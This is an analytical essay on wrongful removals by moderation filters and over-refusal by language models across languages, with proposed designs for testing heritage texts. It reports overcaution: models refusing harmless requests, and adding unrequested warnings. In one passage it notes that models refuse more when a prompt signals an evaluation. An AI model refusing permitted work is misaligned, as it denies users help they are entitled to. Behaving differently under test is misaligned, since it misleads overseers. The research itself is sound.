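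Meta now uses language models for some enforcement work, such as taking posts that are probably harmless out of the human review queue. In principle, this could prevent false positives, because a model that recognised a famous poem could clear it before a hurried reviewer saw it. The Board warned that these tools must examine whole posts. A model given only the second image of the Argentine poem would have the same difficulty as the human reviewers.

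### What the appeals leave out

These cases cannot provide a false positive rate. The Board hears only from people who keep appealing, and it selects a small number of their cases. Its decisions do not show how many poems and prayers Meta correctly left online, or how many users accepted a wrongful removal.

The cases are also weaker evidence against classifiers than they may seem, because people made many of the decisions.

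| Post | Flagged by | Removed by |
|---|---|---|
| Wampum belt | Classifiers | Human reviewer |
| Simonov's poem | Another user | Human reviewer |
| Korean poem | Not stated | Not stated |
| Poem about Cabral | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Alhamdulillah" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Himba photograph | Classifier | Classifier |
| Himba dance video | Classifier | Human reviewer |
| Argentine poem | Automated system | Human reviewer |

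Software is known to have removed only one of these posts by itself, the Himba photograph, which did break the written rule. In three other cases, software drew a reviewer's attention to a post that might otherwise have stayed up. Better classifiers could have prevented those three removals, but so could giving reviewers better instructions or showing them the whole post.

The posts were in English, Russian, Korean, French, Spanish and Arabic, none of which is a low-resource language. Users who write in Quechua or Chakma may have worse experiences or may attract less attention from moderators, but the Board's cases don't show which.

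Meta could publish much better evidence, but it declined the Board's request to report error rates, by region and language, for its policy on dangerous people and organisations.

### A survey of speakers of four languages

Surveys can include people who never appeal a removal. For *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. They also interviewed users, moderators, activists and company staff. The study, published by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, covers Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua.

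Overall, 41% of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted.

| Language | Reported a removal or restriction | Worried about removals | A leading explanation among those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% | 78% | The platform wanted to silence their opinions |
| Quechua | 42% | 69% | Political reasons |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 62% | Political reasons |
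| Kiswahili | 22% | 50% | They had broken the rules |

These figures count people instead of posts, and nobody checked whether the removed posts had broken the rules, so the figures are not false positive rates. Many of the affected Kiswahili speakers thought their posts had broken the rules. The survey also had no comparison group of English speakers, so it cannot show that speakers of these four languages lose more posts than other people do.

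The differences between languages could reflect what people were posting about. Maghrebi Arabic speakers described frequent restrictions on posts about the war in Gaza, and Tamil speakers suspected that platforms suppressed posts about politicians and parties. Neither pattern is much evidence of how platforms handle folk songs or scripture, which were not a separate category in the survey.

Political and cultural material can overlap, however. Tamil users reported cropping or blurring images connected with the Sri Lankan civil war to avoid removal. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*, an article on the Tamil part of the study, mentions the burning of the Jaffna Library, which destroyed nearly 100,000 Tamil texts. The loss helps explain why Sri Lankan Tamil has fewer digital resources than other Tamil dialects. A post about the library could involve both literary heritage and political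 conflict, so a filter that restricts posts about the conflict could also suppress the history.

The interviews provide better evidence of how errors might arise. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they reviewed between 700 and 1,000 items a day and often had to judge dialects they did not speak. Some who handled Tamil posts saw only a machine translation into English, and nobody told them the original language. A reviewer in that position would be unlikely to recognise a line from a classical poem, or to notice that an apparent insult came from the translation software.

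Users have developed ways to avoid filters, often by changing the text. Tamil speakers put spaces or asterisks inside words or reversed the order of characters, while some Arabic speakers left out the dots that distinguish letters. These changes may be a small inconvenience in a casual post, but in a song or prayer they would damage the wording the person wanted to share and make the text harder for others to find.

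### When nobody moderates Quechua

When some Quechua speakers wanted to post something that a platform would probably remove in Spanish, they wrote it in Quechua, because they had found that platforms often left Quechua posts up. This tactic would fail if filters treated every minority language as suspicious.

The tactic also changes how to interpret the survey result for Quechua. In that group, 42% reported a removal or restriction, but some respondents posted only in Spanish and others used both languages. The figure therefore applies to people in Quechua-speaking communities, and the rate for posts written in Quechua could be much lower.

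Former moderators told Elswah and colleagues that one reason for the gap was the policies they worked from, which companies had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the offensive terms in these policies meant nothing in Quechua, while some harmful Quechua expressions had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no clear rule. A representative of one company said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This surprised many linguists and developers, who thought the technology was not ready.

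Weak moderation harms the same communities. Thakur (2026) studied Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube and found that they faced abuse because of their race, gender and language. The companies' AI tools performed worse in Quechua and failed to protect them. Interviewees in the four-language study also reported more harassment when they posted in Quechua than in Spanish.

A folk singer's bawdy Quechua song may therefore stay up, along with abusive comments under the video. This could change as companies automate more of their moderation. Elswah and colleagues found that companies already use language models for Quechua. If these models catch more abuse but learn little about Quechua songs and stories, they could wrongly flag more of them even as moderation improves overall.

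### Minority experts judge a model's explanations

One response is to give a model more knowledge of the community concerned. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, tried this with Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and the Chakma, the largest Indigenous one. Over about a month, 11 members of each community shared posts they found insensitive and explained why, drawing on scripture, rituals, reports about Indigenous rights and their own experience. The collection contained 132 examples, 53 aimed at Hindus and 79 at the Chakma.

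The researchers asked GPT-4 whether posts from the collection might be hateful, hurtful or culturally insensitive. They tested the model by itself and with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searched the collection for related examples and explanations and added them to the prompt. One expert from each community then compared the two sets of answers for ten randomly chosen posts.

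Without the added material, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in a post that mocked people who wanted the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most of Bangladesh's Indigenous minorities live. The Chakma expert objected to this answer. With the material, GPT-4 called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording, and the expert considered this answer more accurate. In both cases, GPT-4 missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in another post, written in Bengali slang with Latin letters.

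The Hindu expert found most answers somewhat correct but thought GPT-4's were shallow without the community's help. For the statement "Hindus should not worship idols", the improved answer explained that some Hindus use idols to express devotion and connect with God.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the test posts came from the same collection that the software searched. The model could therefore find the community's explanation of the post it was judging. A fairer test would use posts from outside the collection. Two experts and ten posts are also too few to measure accuracy, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that such a small panel makes the results subjective.

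*Mod-Guide* deals with missed harm rather than wrongful removal. Because every post in the collection had offended someone, the study could not measure how often either version would flag a harmless one. The researchers also converted all the material into Bengali, the majority's language, so the results do not show how well GPT-4 handles text in Chakma.

Community knowledge could reduce false positives if it included explanations of why a rude wedding song or a violent legend is acceptable. A collection of only offensive examples might instead make a model more likely to flag any text on the same subjects. For example, the Hindu expert considered the statement about idols insensitive as a general criticism of Hindus, especially from an outsider, but also pointed out that some Hindu schools of thought reject idols. A filter that learned only the objection might flag those schools' own religious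 writings.

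## Refusal rates compared across languages

Refusal benchmarks compare languages more directly than platform cases and surveys can. Researchers assemble harmless requests in several languages, send them to language models and count the refusals. Results differ on whether models refuse more often in other languages than in English, partly because researchers tested different kinds of requests and chose them in different ways.

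### MORBench and the decision boundary

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, present MORBench, a set of 8,400 prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Italian, German and Spanish. Language models wrote and screened the prompts:

1. Mixtral, an open model, wrote toxic prompts in each language, in 12 categories such as hate, privacy and politics.
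2. Mixtral rewrote each toxic prompt as five prompts that sound risky but ask for nothing harmful.
3. The team used other models to screen out rewrites that were still toxic.
4. For each language and category, the team kept the 100 prompts that seemed most likely to provoke a refusal.

One English prompt is a request for a humorous picture of a well-known politician that respects the politician's rights. LLaMA2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, refused on the grounds that it could not create disrespectful content.

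The last step depends on the team's explanation of over-refusal. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. When Pan and colleagues reduced these lists to two dimensions and plotted them, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters. The harmless prompts that models tend to refuse often lay near the border between the clusters, which the team calls the safety decision boundary. To find more prompts of this kind, the team gave each candidate a score:

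*score = cosine of the angle between (candidate − average harmful prompt) and (average wrongly refused prompt − average harmful prompt).*

A candidate prompt scores high if it differs from harmful prompts in the same direction as known false positives do. Choosing high-scoring prompts raised refusals sharply in English but much less in other languages, as in the results for LLaMA2 13B.

| Language | Refused before selection | Refused after selection |
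|---|---|---|
| English | 6% | 33% |
| Japanese | 7% | 12% |
| German | 3% | 9% |
| Spanish | 4% | 7% |
| Chinese | 5% | 6% |
| French | 4% | 6% |
| Italian | 3% | 3% |

Before the team selected prompts, refusal rates were similar across the seven languages, so the high English rate largely results from how the team chose them. Elsewhere the study gives slightly different final figures for French and Japanese (7% each), but the pattern is the same.

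Pan and colleagues conclude that models tend to be more cautious in languages where their safety training is weaker, noting that LLaMA2 models generally refused more in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. But English, which makes up about 90% of LLaMA2's training text, does not fit this explanation. LLaMA2 7B refused 61% of the final English prompts, compared with 16% in Japanese, 8% in French, 6% in Chinese and 1% in Italian. Mixtral wrote the prompts separately in each language instead of translating one set, so the English prompts may have sounded more dangerous.

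The decision boundary is a better description of over-refusal than an explanation of it. Unsurprisingly, a model that often refuses a harmless prompt represents that prompt much like harmful ones. Further training on prompts near the boundary lowered LLaMA2's refusals on MORBench only from 32.6% to 31.8%.

### Requests to clean up hateful posts

Cleaning up a hateful post, like translating an abusive old poem, is a harmless task that involves offensive material. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts without the abuse while keeping the original meaning. Nine models received English posts, and five smaller ones also received posts in German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean.

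Another language model, Phi-4, judged the answers. In a check of 200 answers, it agreed with the human consensus on 87%. The team also counted an answer as a refusal if the model did the task but added moral advice, so the rates are not directly comparable with those of studies that define refusal more strictly.

In English, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Among the other languages, Spanish had the highest rates, at more than 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and Chinese had the lowest, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Im and colleagues suspect that the Chinese rates were low because the models often missed the abuse.

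Swear words explain only part of the difference. They appeared in more than 30% of the Spanish posts that Qwen2.5 7B refused and more than 25% of those that Gemma refused. The shares were about 4% to 8% in French and 2% to 7% in German, Korean and Chinese. Most of the refused Spanish posts contained no swear words, although Im and colleagues conclude that swear words largely drove the Spanish refusals. The Spanish collection may also have contained more swearing overall than the others.

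The posts came from a different collection in each language, so the team acknowledges that it could not isolate the effect of language. It came closer in a further experiment, in which it translated one set of English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini clean them up, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Since the posts were the same, language probably made a difference, although the translation into Chinese may also have softened the abuse. This workaround would be a poor choice for literature, because two rounds of machine translation would change the wording a scholar wanted to study.

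Refusal rates also varied by subject. For each subject, Im and colleagues divided its share of refused posts by its share of all posts. In English, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies, so all three were overrepresented among refusals. In Chinese, posts about religion drew relatively few refusals. A model may therefore refuse religious content more often in one language than in another.

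### The same questions in several languages

The clearest way to test for a language effect is to ask the same questions in each language. *HealMed* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in nine languages. Two medical experts checked every translation. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

GPT-4o refused 16 of the 3,600 open-ended questions (0.44%). Eight of the refused questions were in Zulu (2% of the Zulu questions), six were in Swahili (1.5%), one was in Chinese and one was in Thai. None were in English. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 refused two questions (0.06%), neither of them in Swahili or Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

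These results are good evidence that GPT-4o was more likely to refuse in two African languages, though the counts are small. But medical questions rarely sound threatening, so a model could pass this test and still refuse a war poem. Poor answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Across the ten models the researchers scored, 60% of Zulu answers received less than 3 out of 5, compared with 10% of English answers.

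Two other comparisons found less difference in refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of 50 harmless XSTest prompts into Spanish or Chinese. None of the four models showed a detectable change in refusals, but the estimates ranged from 8 percentage points fewer to 6 points more, so a set this small could miss a moderate effect. *TukaBench* (2026) used harmless prompts in English and six African languages. Models often refused about half of them. The clearer difference between languages was that prompts in African languages produced more off-topic or incoherent answers.

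*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 languages, including Malay and Bengali, with a mixture of translated, adapted and locally collected material. Its harmless prompts are ones that models are likely to mistake for risky. The oversensitivity rate averages how often a model wrongly picks out prompts as unsafe in a multiple-choice test and how often it refuses harmless prompts sent as ordinary requests. A model could therefore have a high rate without refusing many harmless requests.

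Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high oversensitivity rates in Arabic and Thai. Its vulnerability scores, where lower is safer, were also unusually low in those languages, at 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai against 14.0 in English. One would expect both results from a model that simply refuses more readily in Arabic and Thai. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training included too few borderline examples in the two languages.

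| Study | Harmless requests | Were refusals more common outside English? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Prompts that sound risky | No; LLaMA2 refused far more in English after selection |
| Im and colleagues | Cleaning up hateful posts | Usually not, but Spanish rates were high |
| *HealMed* | Medical questions | Yes for GPT-4o in Swahili and Zulu; barely for newer models |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | XSTest prompts, partly translated | No detectable difference |
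| *TukaBench* | Harmless prompts in African languages | No clear difference; more off-topic answers |
| Ning and colleagues | Prompts easily mistaken for risky | High oversensitivity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Arabic and Thai |

The evidence does not support a general rule that models refuse more harmless requests outside English. The choice of model often matters more than the language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones and tested the resulting prompts in 60 languages. On average, Gemma 4 31B refused 3.2% of them and GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. The true rates of false refusal may be lower, because human raters agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

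### When models refuse too little

The opposite failure, answering harmful prompts that should be refused, is better documented. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. All four refused far fewer of the Somali ones. Dahir then added 50 harmless Somali prompts to test how well the models handled the language at all.

| Model | Harmful English prompts refused | Harmful Somali prompts refused | Unclear answers to harmful Somali prompts | Harmless Somali prompts refused | Helpful answers to harmless Somali prompts |
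|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 4% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 81% | 0% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 91% | 34% | 2% |

Although the models refused fewer harmful requests, three of them mostly gave unclear answers, which were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, instead of helping. Llama refused none of the harmless Somali prompts, but almost none of its answers were useful, so a low rate of false refusals does not mean that a model is useful to Somali speakers.

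Aya refused 34% of harmless prompts but only 5% of harmful ones. The two figures are hard to compare because the prompts had different subjects and Dahir labelled the answers to the harmless prompts by hand, while a language model labelled most of the other answers. Aya's makers also don't list Somali among its supported languages. Dahir did not run a matching set of harmless prompts in English, so the study cannot show whether any of the models over-refuse more in Somali.

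### How both failures can occur

A model can refuse too many harmless requests and too few harmful ones in the same language. If it distinguishes the two kinds poorly, the scores it gives them overlap, and any threshold will block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. If it understands very little of the language, few requests of either kind may score high enough to be refused.

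*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that the models it tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In low-resource languages, the models often answered both harmful and harmless prompts.

Yet the researchers could usually distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the models' internal representations. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most of the 23 languages scored above 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance. But the internal signal was smaller in low-resource languages. This resembles a filter that ranks texts fairly well but gives them all lower scores, so fewer exceed a threshold suited to English.

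Making a model refuse more readily in such a language also tends to increase false positives. Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Apertus 8B may be an example. The model answered 10.1% of translated harmful prompts unsafely and refused 10.2% of harmless ones. Its successor, version 1.5, cut unsafe answers to 1.9% but refused 25.1% of the harmless prompts. Both rates can be low, however. Qwen3.5 27B answered only 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts unsafely and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones.

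### The "dual curse" and a Javanese history lesson

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that models give speakers of low-resource languages more harmful content (the "harmfulness curse") and less useful help (the "relevance curse"). Of the 207 safety studies they reviewed, only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

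In their most striking example, a student who asks in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 gets a refusal, while an English speaker who asks the same question gets a thoughtful answer. If this is common, it would matter for anyone working with memoirs or oral histories of the period.

Lucas and colleagues credit their example of a refusal to Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. But Shen and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers to malicious prompts, so their results cannot show how often it refused a harmless history question. Their "relevance curse" is a rise in nonsensical or off-topic answers, not in refusals. Lucas and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another, although the 2024 study predates GPT-5. Their conference slides show the question and a refusal in Javanese, but not the model's name or the number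 of attempts.

Shen and colleagues' figures show that GPT-4 refused fewer malicious prompts in Javanese than in Chinese, where it refused all of them. In Javanese, it gave on-topic responses to 79% of the prompts, and 34% of those responses were harmful. This works out to about 27% harmful answers, 52% refusals and 21% off-topic answers.

The history example is plausible but only an illustration. Researchers could check it with little effort by sending the question to a current model many times in both languages and having Javanese speakers read the answers.

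The paper's explanation also fits missed harm better than false refusals. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. Lucas and colleagues report that reward models choose correctly only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. Safety training would then have little effect in those languages, which explains why models answer harmful requests but not why they would refuse harmless ones that they answer in English.

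Even so, the paper sensibly proposes that developers report two figures for each language, since no single measure is enough. One is how often attacks succeed, and the other is how often a model refuses requests that the community concerned considers legitimate.

### Is over-refusal shrinking?

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked refusals by asking models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social topics. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

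The improvement was uneven. GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. A model could therefore refuse a historian's passage that it had accepted a month earlier. The study tested DeepSeek in English and Chinese but covered no low-resource languages.

The medical results also suggest progress, since GPT-4o's refusals in Swahili and Zulu had disappeared in GPT-5.4, but refusals increased in Apertus. Over-refusal has fallen in some leading models, though these comparisons do not establish a steady decline across languages.

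Test conditions can also distort the trend. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), four models refused 4.3% to 8.6% of harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages when the prompt suggested ordinary use. When the prompt explicitly mentioned an evaluation, they refused 7.8% to 12.0%. Newer models that are better at recognising tests could therefore appear more cautious in a benchmark than they are with users.

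Automatic refusal counts are also unreliable in some languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that an existing multilingual refusal detector had an F1 score below 70%, while one trained on African languages scored above 90%. A detector that misses refusals in Hausa, for example, would make a model look more helpful in that language than it is.

### No heritage texts in the main benchmarks

None of the main benchmarks measures how models treat heritage texts. MORBench consists of machine-written prompts, and the detoxification study used hateful and offensive posts. LinguaSafe draws on online forums, social media and existing safety tests, and HealMed uses medical questions. Dahir's harmless prompts were a basic check of competence in Somali. Neuwinger and colleagues added local groups, events and institutions to some of their harmful prompts, but a short request that names a local institution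 is very different from a poem or a legend.

The refusal rates in these studies can't be applied to heritage texts, and the differences between languages may not hold for those texts either. A model might handle a famous Arabic epic better than an obscure English one because it learned more about the Arabic one in training, even if it refuses more everyday requests in Arabic than in English.

The detoxification study is the closest match because its models had to work with offensive text for a harmless purpose. It gives good reason to suspect that some models would refuse to translate a villain's curse or a sectarian poem. But a hateful post is usually short and recent, while a folk tale may surround one insult with pages of harmless narrative. Researchers would have to test models on such tales to find out how often the models refuse them.

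## How a multilingual test could measure the problem

Researchers design most multilingual safety tests to find harmful answers rather than harmless requests that a filter blocks. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, reviews 37 benchmarks. Of the 27 that deal with safety, only five systematically measure false positives or over-refusal, and seven ignore them.

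One of those five tested a defence that blocks statistically unusual text, on the theory that attackers write strange prompts. The defence blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages, which shows how much the other four may miss. An archaic prayer or a ballad in dialect would probably look unusual too.

Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight of the 37 benchmarks. Most of the others mix native, translated and machine-written text, and Mustafa and Wu found that translation from English dominates.

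The lack of false positive tests is a bigger problem than the pooling of scores across languages. On a scale from 0 to 2, the safety benchmarks averaged 1.44 for reporting results by language and 0.93 for over-refusal. Mustafa and Wu complain that many benchmarks publish figures for each language without analysing the gaps between them. The scores are approximate, since two raters agreed exactly on only 51% of the items they both scored.

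An earlier review, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), found a similar bias towards English. It examined nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences and workshops, 28% of which turned out not to concern safety. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Researchers mostly studied other languages in large groups, which makes it hard to examine any one of them closely. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

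In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) found that only 7.7% of the datasets they reviewed included any of the languages with the least digital text.

### What XL-SafetyBench measures

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these weaknesses. It has 5,500 test cases across ten country-language pairs, including Indonesia with Indonesian and Türkiye with Turkish. Language models drafted the cases, and two native speakers per country chose the final ones. The two speakers agreed on whether a case was valid 92.7% to 98.1% of the time, but agreed only moderately in their quality ratings.

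Of the cases, 4,500 are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, often with local details such as a fraud involving Korean housing deposits. The other 1,000 test whether a model notices a cultural mistake in an everyday request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful.

The benchmark's "neutral-safe rate" is the share of attack prompts that receive an irrelevant or incoherent reply, rather than harmful help or a proper refusal. A high rate suggests that a model seems safe because it did not understand the request. Several models built for particular countries showed this pattern. The rate does not measure false positives, because it covers only attack prompts. The cultural cases do not measure them either, because their scoring rewards a model for raising concerns and does not count refusals of harmless texts.

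A heritage test could still borrow two things from XL-SafetyBench: paired native reviewers and a separate category for incoherent replies.

### Choosing the texts and tasks

The closest published precedent for a heritage test comes from a Swiss court. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked language models to translate and summarise passages from criminal rulings, many of which describe sexual abuse. They used machine translation to produce 100 passages in French, German, Italian and English, then varied the task, output language and instruction language to create 5,200 prompts. The rulings are not heritage texts, but court staff, like historians, need a faithful version of a disturbing document they already have.

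Wuhrmann and colleagues chose passages for the severity of their content, not because models had refused them. This avoids a weakness of MORBench, whose results depended heavily on how its team selected prompts. But Wuhrmann's group used language models to rank severity, which would be risky in a language that the models handle poorly.

For heritage texts, community experts should choose the works. This step is a proposal, although native speakers have written safety tests before. Thirty Bengali speakers, for example, wrote 3,000 items for one benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review. The experts could draw two samples:

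- A random sample from an archive would show how often a filter makes mistakes on the collection as a whole.
- A sample of passages with violence, sex, curses or religious abuse would show which material causes the most trouble. Its error rate would not apply to the whole archive.

The experts would label each passage before anyone ran a filter on it. Passages with disputed labels need their own category, and who should settle the disputes is a separate question.

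Each passage should then appear in several tasks, such as translation, a summary, a catalogue entry and notes for students. The Swiss study also combined passages with tasks in this way, but the catalogue entry and student notes would be new.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books in English, half of them formally challenged in US schools or libraries. With one of their 17 prompts, warnings were 19 percentage points more common for the challenged books. With another, they were 1.5 points less common, so a test with only one prompt could have supported either conclusion.

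### Three comparisons for each passage

A tester cannot tell from a single blocked passage why the filter blocked it. Comparing the original with three other versions would help, as with the invented wedding couplet about the "fat" bride and the "fool at the gate".

| Version | Example | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Modern paraphrase in the same language | The couplet in everyday words | Whether old or poetic wording causes the flag |
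| Translation into a widely used language | The couplet in Spanish | Whether the original language causes the flag |
| Harmful control | A new message that threatens a real couple | Whether the filter catches real abuse |

Researchers have tried parts of this design. The Swiss study compared translations of the same passages, and Neuwinger and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless versions. No published study appears to have combined all three comparisons for heritage texts.

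The comparisons work only if the meaning stays the same, so speakers of each language would need to check every paraphrase and translation. Automatic checks can fail badly. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes using software to reject translations that softened harmful prompts. In an Amharic trial, the software rejected 29 of 30 translations that another automatic check and a manual review had found accurate.

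The test also needs to vary the output language. In the Swiss study, Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German.

### Recording what happened

For every request, researchers should save the full reply, any error code or category scores, the model version and the filter settings. They could then sort the results by what the user received and which component was responsible:

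- a block by a moderation classifier
- a refusal by the language model
- an incoherent or off-topic reply
- an answer that omits part of the passage
- a complete answer with an added warning
- a complete answer without a warning

Published tests use some of these categories, but the full list is a proposal. *TukaBench*, for example, separates refusals from off-topic replies. Researchers could also run pre-training filters on the passages, since those filters do not need a user's request.

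A test should count warnings separately from refusals, because refusal rates alone can be misleading. In the Swiss study, Gemma 4 refused only 0.2% of translations but added a warning to 26.5%. A warning can change how a reader sees the text even though it doesn't block it, and an archive might have to remove hundreds by hand. Yu and colleagues found refusals in only 0.07% of replies about books, but warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for challenged books. Their prompts named books and did not ask models to translate passages, so the low refusal rate may not apply to translation.

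The test should send each request at least three times. Wuhrmann and colleagues did this and attributed 27% of the variation in their results to chance. The repeats should include requests that succeeded the first time. Tekgürler resent only the untranslated Ottoman passages, which could lower the number of blocks but not raise it.

### Checking the refusal detector

A large test produces too many replies for people to read, so researchers use software to find refusals. The software's mistakes can distort comparisons between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) checked one such detector by hand in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. The detector flagged answers to prompts about Americans and North Koreans if they were very short or contained phrases such as "I can't".

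In the first set of 360 replies, the detector flagged 67, of which 63 were real refusals, so its precision was 94%. All four errors were full answers to prompts about North Koreans, a pattern that the overall precision figure does not show.

In the second set, the original detector missed 20 refusals, all in replies about North Koreans, because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Correcting the detector raised the measured refusal rate for North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for Americans.

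Kashif and colleagues searched for other refusal phrases and found none, but they did not estimate the detector's recall from a random sample of unflagged replies. For a heritage test, speakers of each language should read random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies in that language.

English refusal detectors are especially unreliable when a model replies in another language. While the HaloGuard developers were translating their data, an English keyword detector missed a refusal written in Swahili. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes French and German detectors whose keywords came from models' refusals in those languages, not from a translated English list. The same method would suit smaller languages if researchers first collected enough refusals in them.

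### How many texts a test needs

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of Spanish folk tales and 10% of Quechua ones. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. A standard formula then gives the number of harmless texts needed in each language:

*n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435*

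Here 0.075 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Of the 435 tales in each language, the filter would wrongly flag about 22 in Spanish and 44 in Quechua. Detecting a smaller difference would take far more texts.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Harmless texts needed per language |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
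| 5% and 7% | 2,213 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

These figures assume different texts in each language. If researchers test the same passages in both languages, they often need fewer of them. Suppose the filter flags 3.5% of passages in both versions, 1.5% only in Spanish and 6.5% only in Quechua. The overall rates are still 5% for Spanish and 10% for Quechua, but about 250 passages would be enough.

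A test needs more passages when several come from the same book, because they share a style and subject. If researchers took ten passages from each work and results within a work were modestly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical), they would need about 830 passages per language instead of 435. It is therefore better to use more works and take fewer passages from each. Repeating runs or adding tasks does not solve this problem, because both reuse the same passages.

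A perfect result is also less reassuring than it seems. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 texts would be

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.*

A filter that makes no errors on 300 texts could still have a true error rate of about 1%, and one that makes no errors on 50 could have a rate of about 6%. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* started with 60 harmless prompts but could use only 50, because the other 10 failed a check in at least one version. A heritage test should allow for similar losses.

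Finding people to choose, paraphrase and translate the passages would be much harder than sending the requests. Researchers would send each system 15,660 requests per language (435 passages × four versions × three tasks × three runs), about as many as the 15,600 that Wuhrmann and colleagues sent to each model.

### Reporting each language separately

An average across languages can hide a serious failure. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, an older open model that averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. The same could happen with false positives if a filter worked well in nine languages and blocked half the poems in the tenth.

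Reporting results separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers compare 20 languages with English at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one false alarm even if no real differences exist. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) widened their margins of error so that their 50 comparisons would all hold at once 95% of the time. A heritage test should do the same, or name a few main comparisons in advance.

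### A separate threshold for each language

Developers can also use separate results to adjust a filter. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) studies deferral, in which a classifier acts only when its confidence is high and sends other texts to a person. The paper tests classifiers for news topics in 16 languages used in Africa and for tweet sentiment in 14, but it does not test safety filters.

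Their method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. For each labelled example, subtract the probability that the classifier gave the correct label from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
2. Find the value *q* that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new text, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
4. If exactly one label remains, assign it automatically. Otherwise, send the text to a person.

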